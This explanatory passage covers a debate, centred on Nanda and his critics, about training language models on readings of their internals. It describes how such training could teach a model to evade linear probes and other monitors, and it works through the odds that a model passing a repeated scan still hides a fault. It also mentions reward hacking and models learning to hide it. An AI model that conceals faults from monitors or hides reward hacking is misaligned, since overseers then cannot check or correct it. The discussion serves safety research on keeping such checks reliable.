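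Nanda thinks critics hold training on internals to a stricter standard than other training. All training rewards some imperfect measure of good behavior, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. He also doubts there is much of a check to lose yet, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts. A commenter replied that developers who train on outputs can still look for hidden faults in the written reasoning, and can look at the activations if they distrust the reasoning. Once they train on the activations, the commenter argued, they have nothing deeper to examine.

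Nanda argues that training against one probe may still leave other ways to check a model's internals. If training defeats one linear probe, a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe or an activation oracle might still work. He worries most about methods that periodically retrain the probe during training, because they put pressure on the model to have nothing that any probe can read, whereas a fixed probe puts pressure on only one direction. But he also expects retraining to make these methods more effective.

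Developers can avoid rewarding a model for readings of its internals by using those readings only to choose training data. Screening examples with a persona vector works this way, as did the search for mismatched translations after researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6. The detector never scores the model's answers during training, so the model has no opportunity to learn what the detector misses.

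Even this uses up some of the check if developers repeat it often enough. Suppose a developer adjusts the data, retrains and scans the model, and starts again whenever the scan finds the fault. The scan misses 10% of faulty models and raises no false alarms. If each attempt has a 50% chance of removing the fault, the chance that a model which passes is still faulty is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

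If the fault is stubborn and each attempt has only a 5% chance of removing it, the figure is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05) = 66%

The scan is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second case, most of the models that pass have a fault the scan missed. Amodei's plan to scan a model, treat it and scan it again has the same weakness. The pressure is far weaker than in reinforcement learning, which may compare millions of responses, and using an unrelated tool for the second scan would remove much of it. But the developer would have to save that tool for the end and not adjust the data again each time the tool found a problem.

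Nanda and his critics agree that researchers need to measure how quickly different kinds of training make different interpretability tools less reliable. They disagree about what developers should do in the meantime. Nanda doesn't expect developers to use internals to train the largest models much soon, because changing the training systems would be a nuisance. One commenter thought the engineering would take a few days. Another predicted that companies would adopt any method that seemed to stop reward hacking, unless someone had already shown that the method taught models to hide the hacking.
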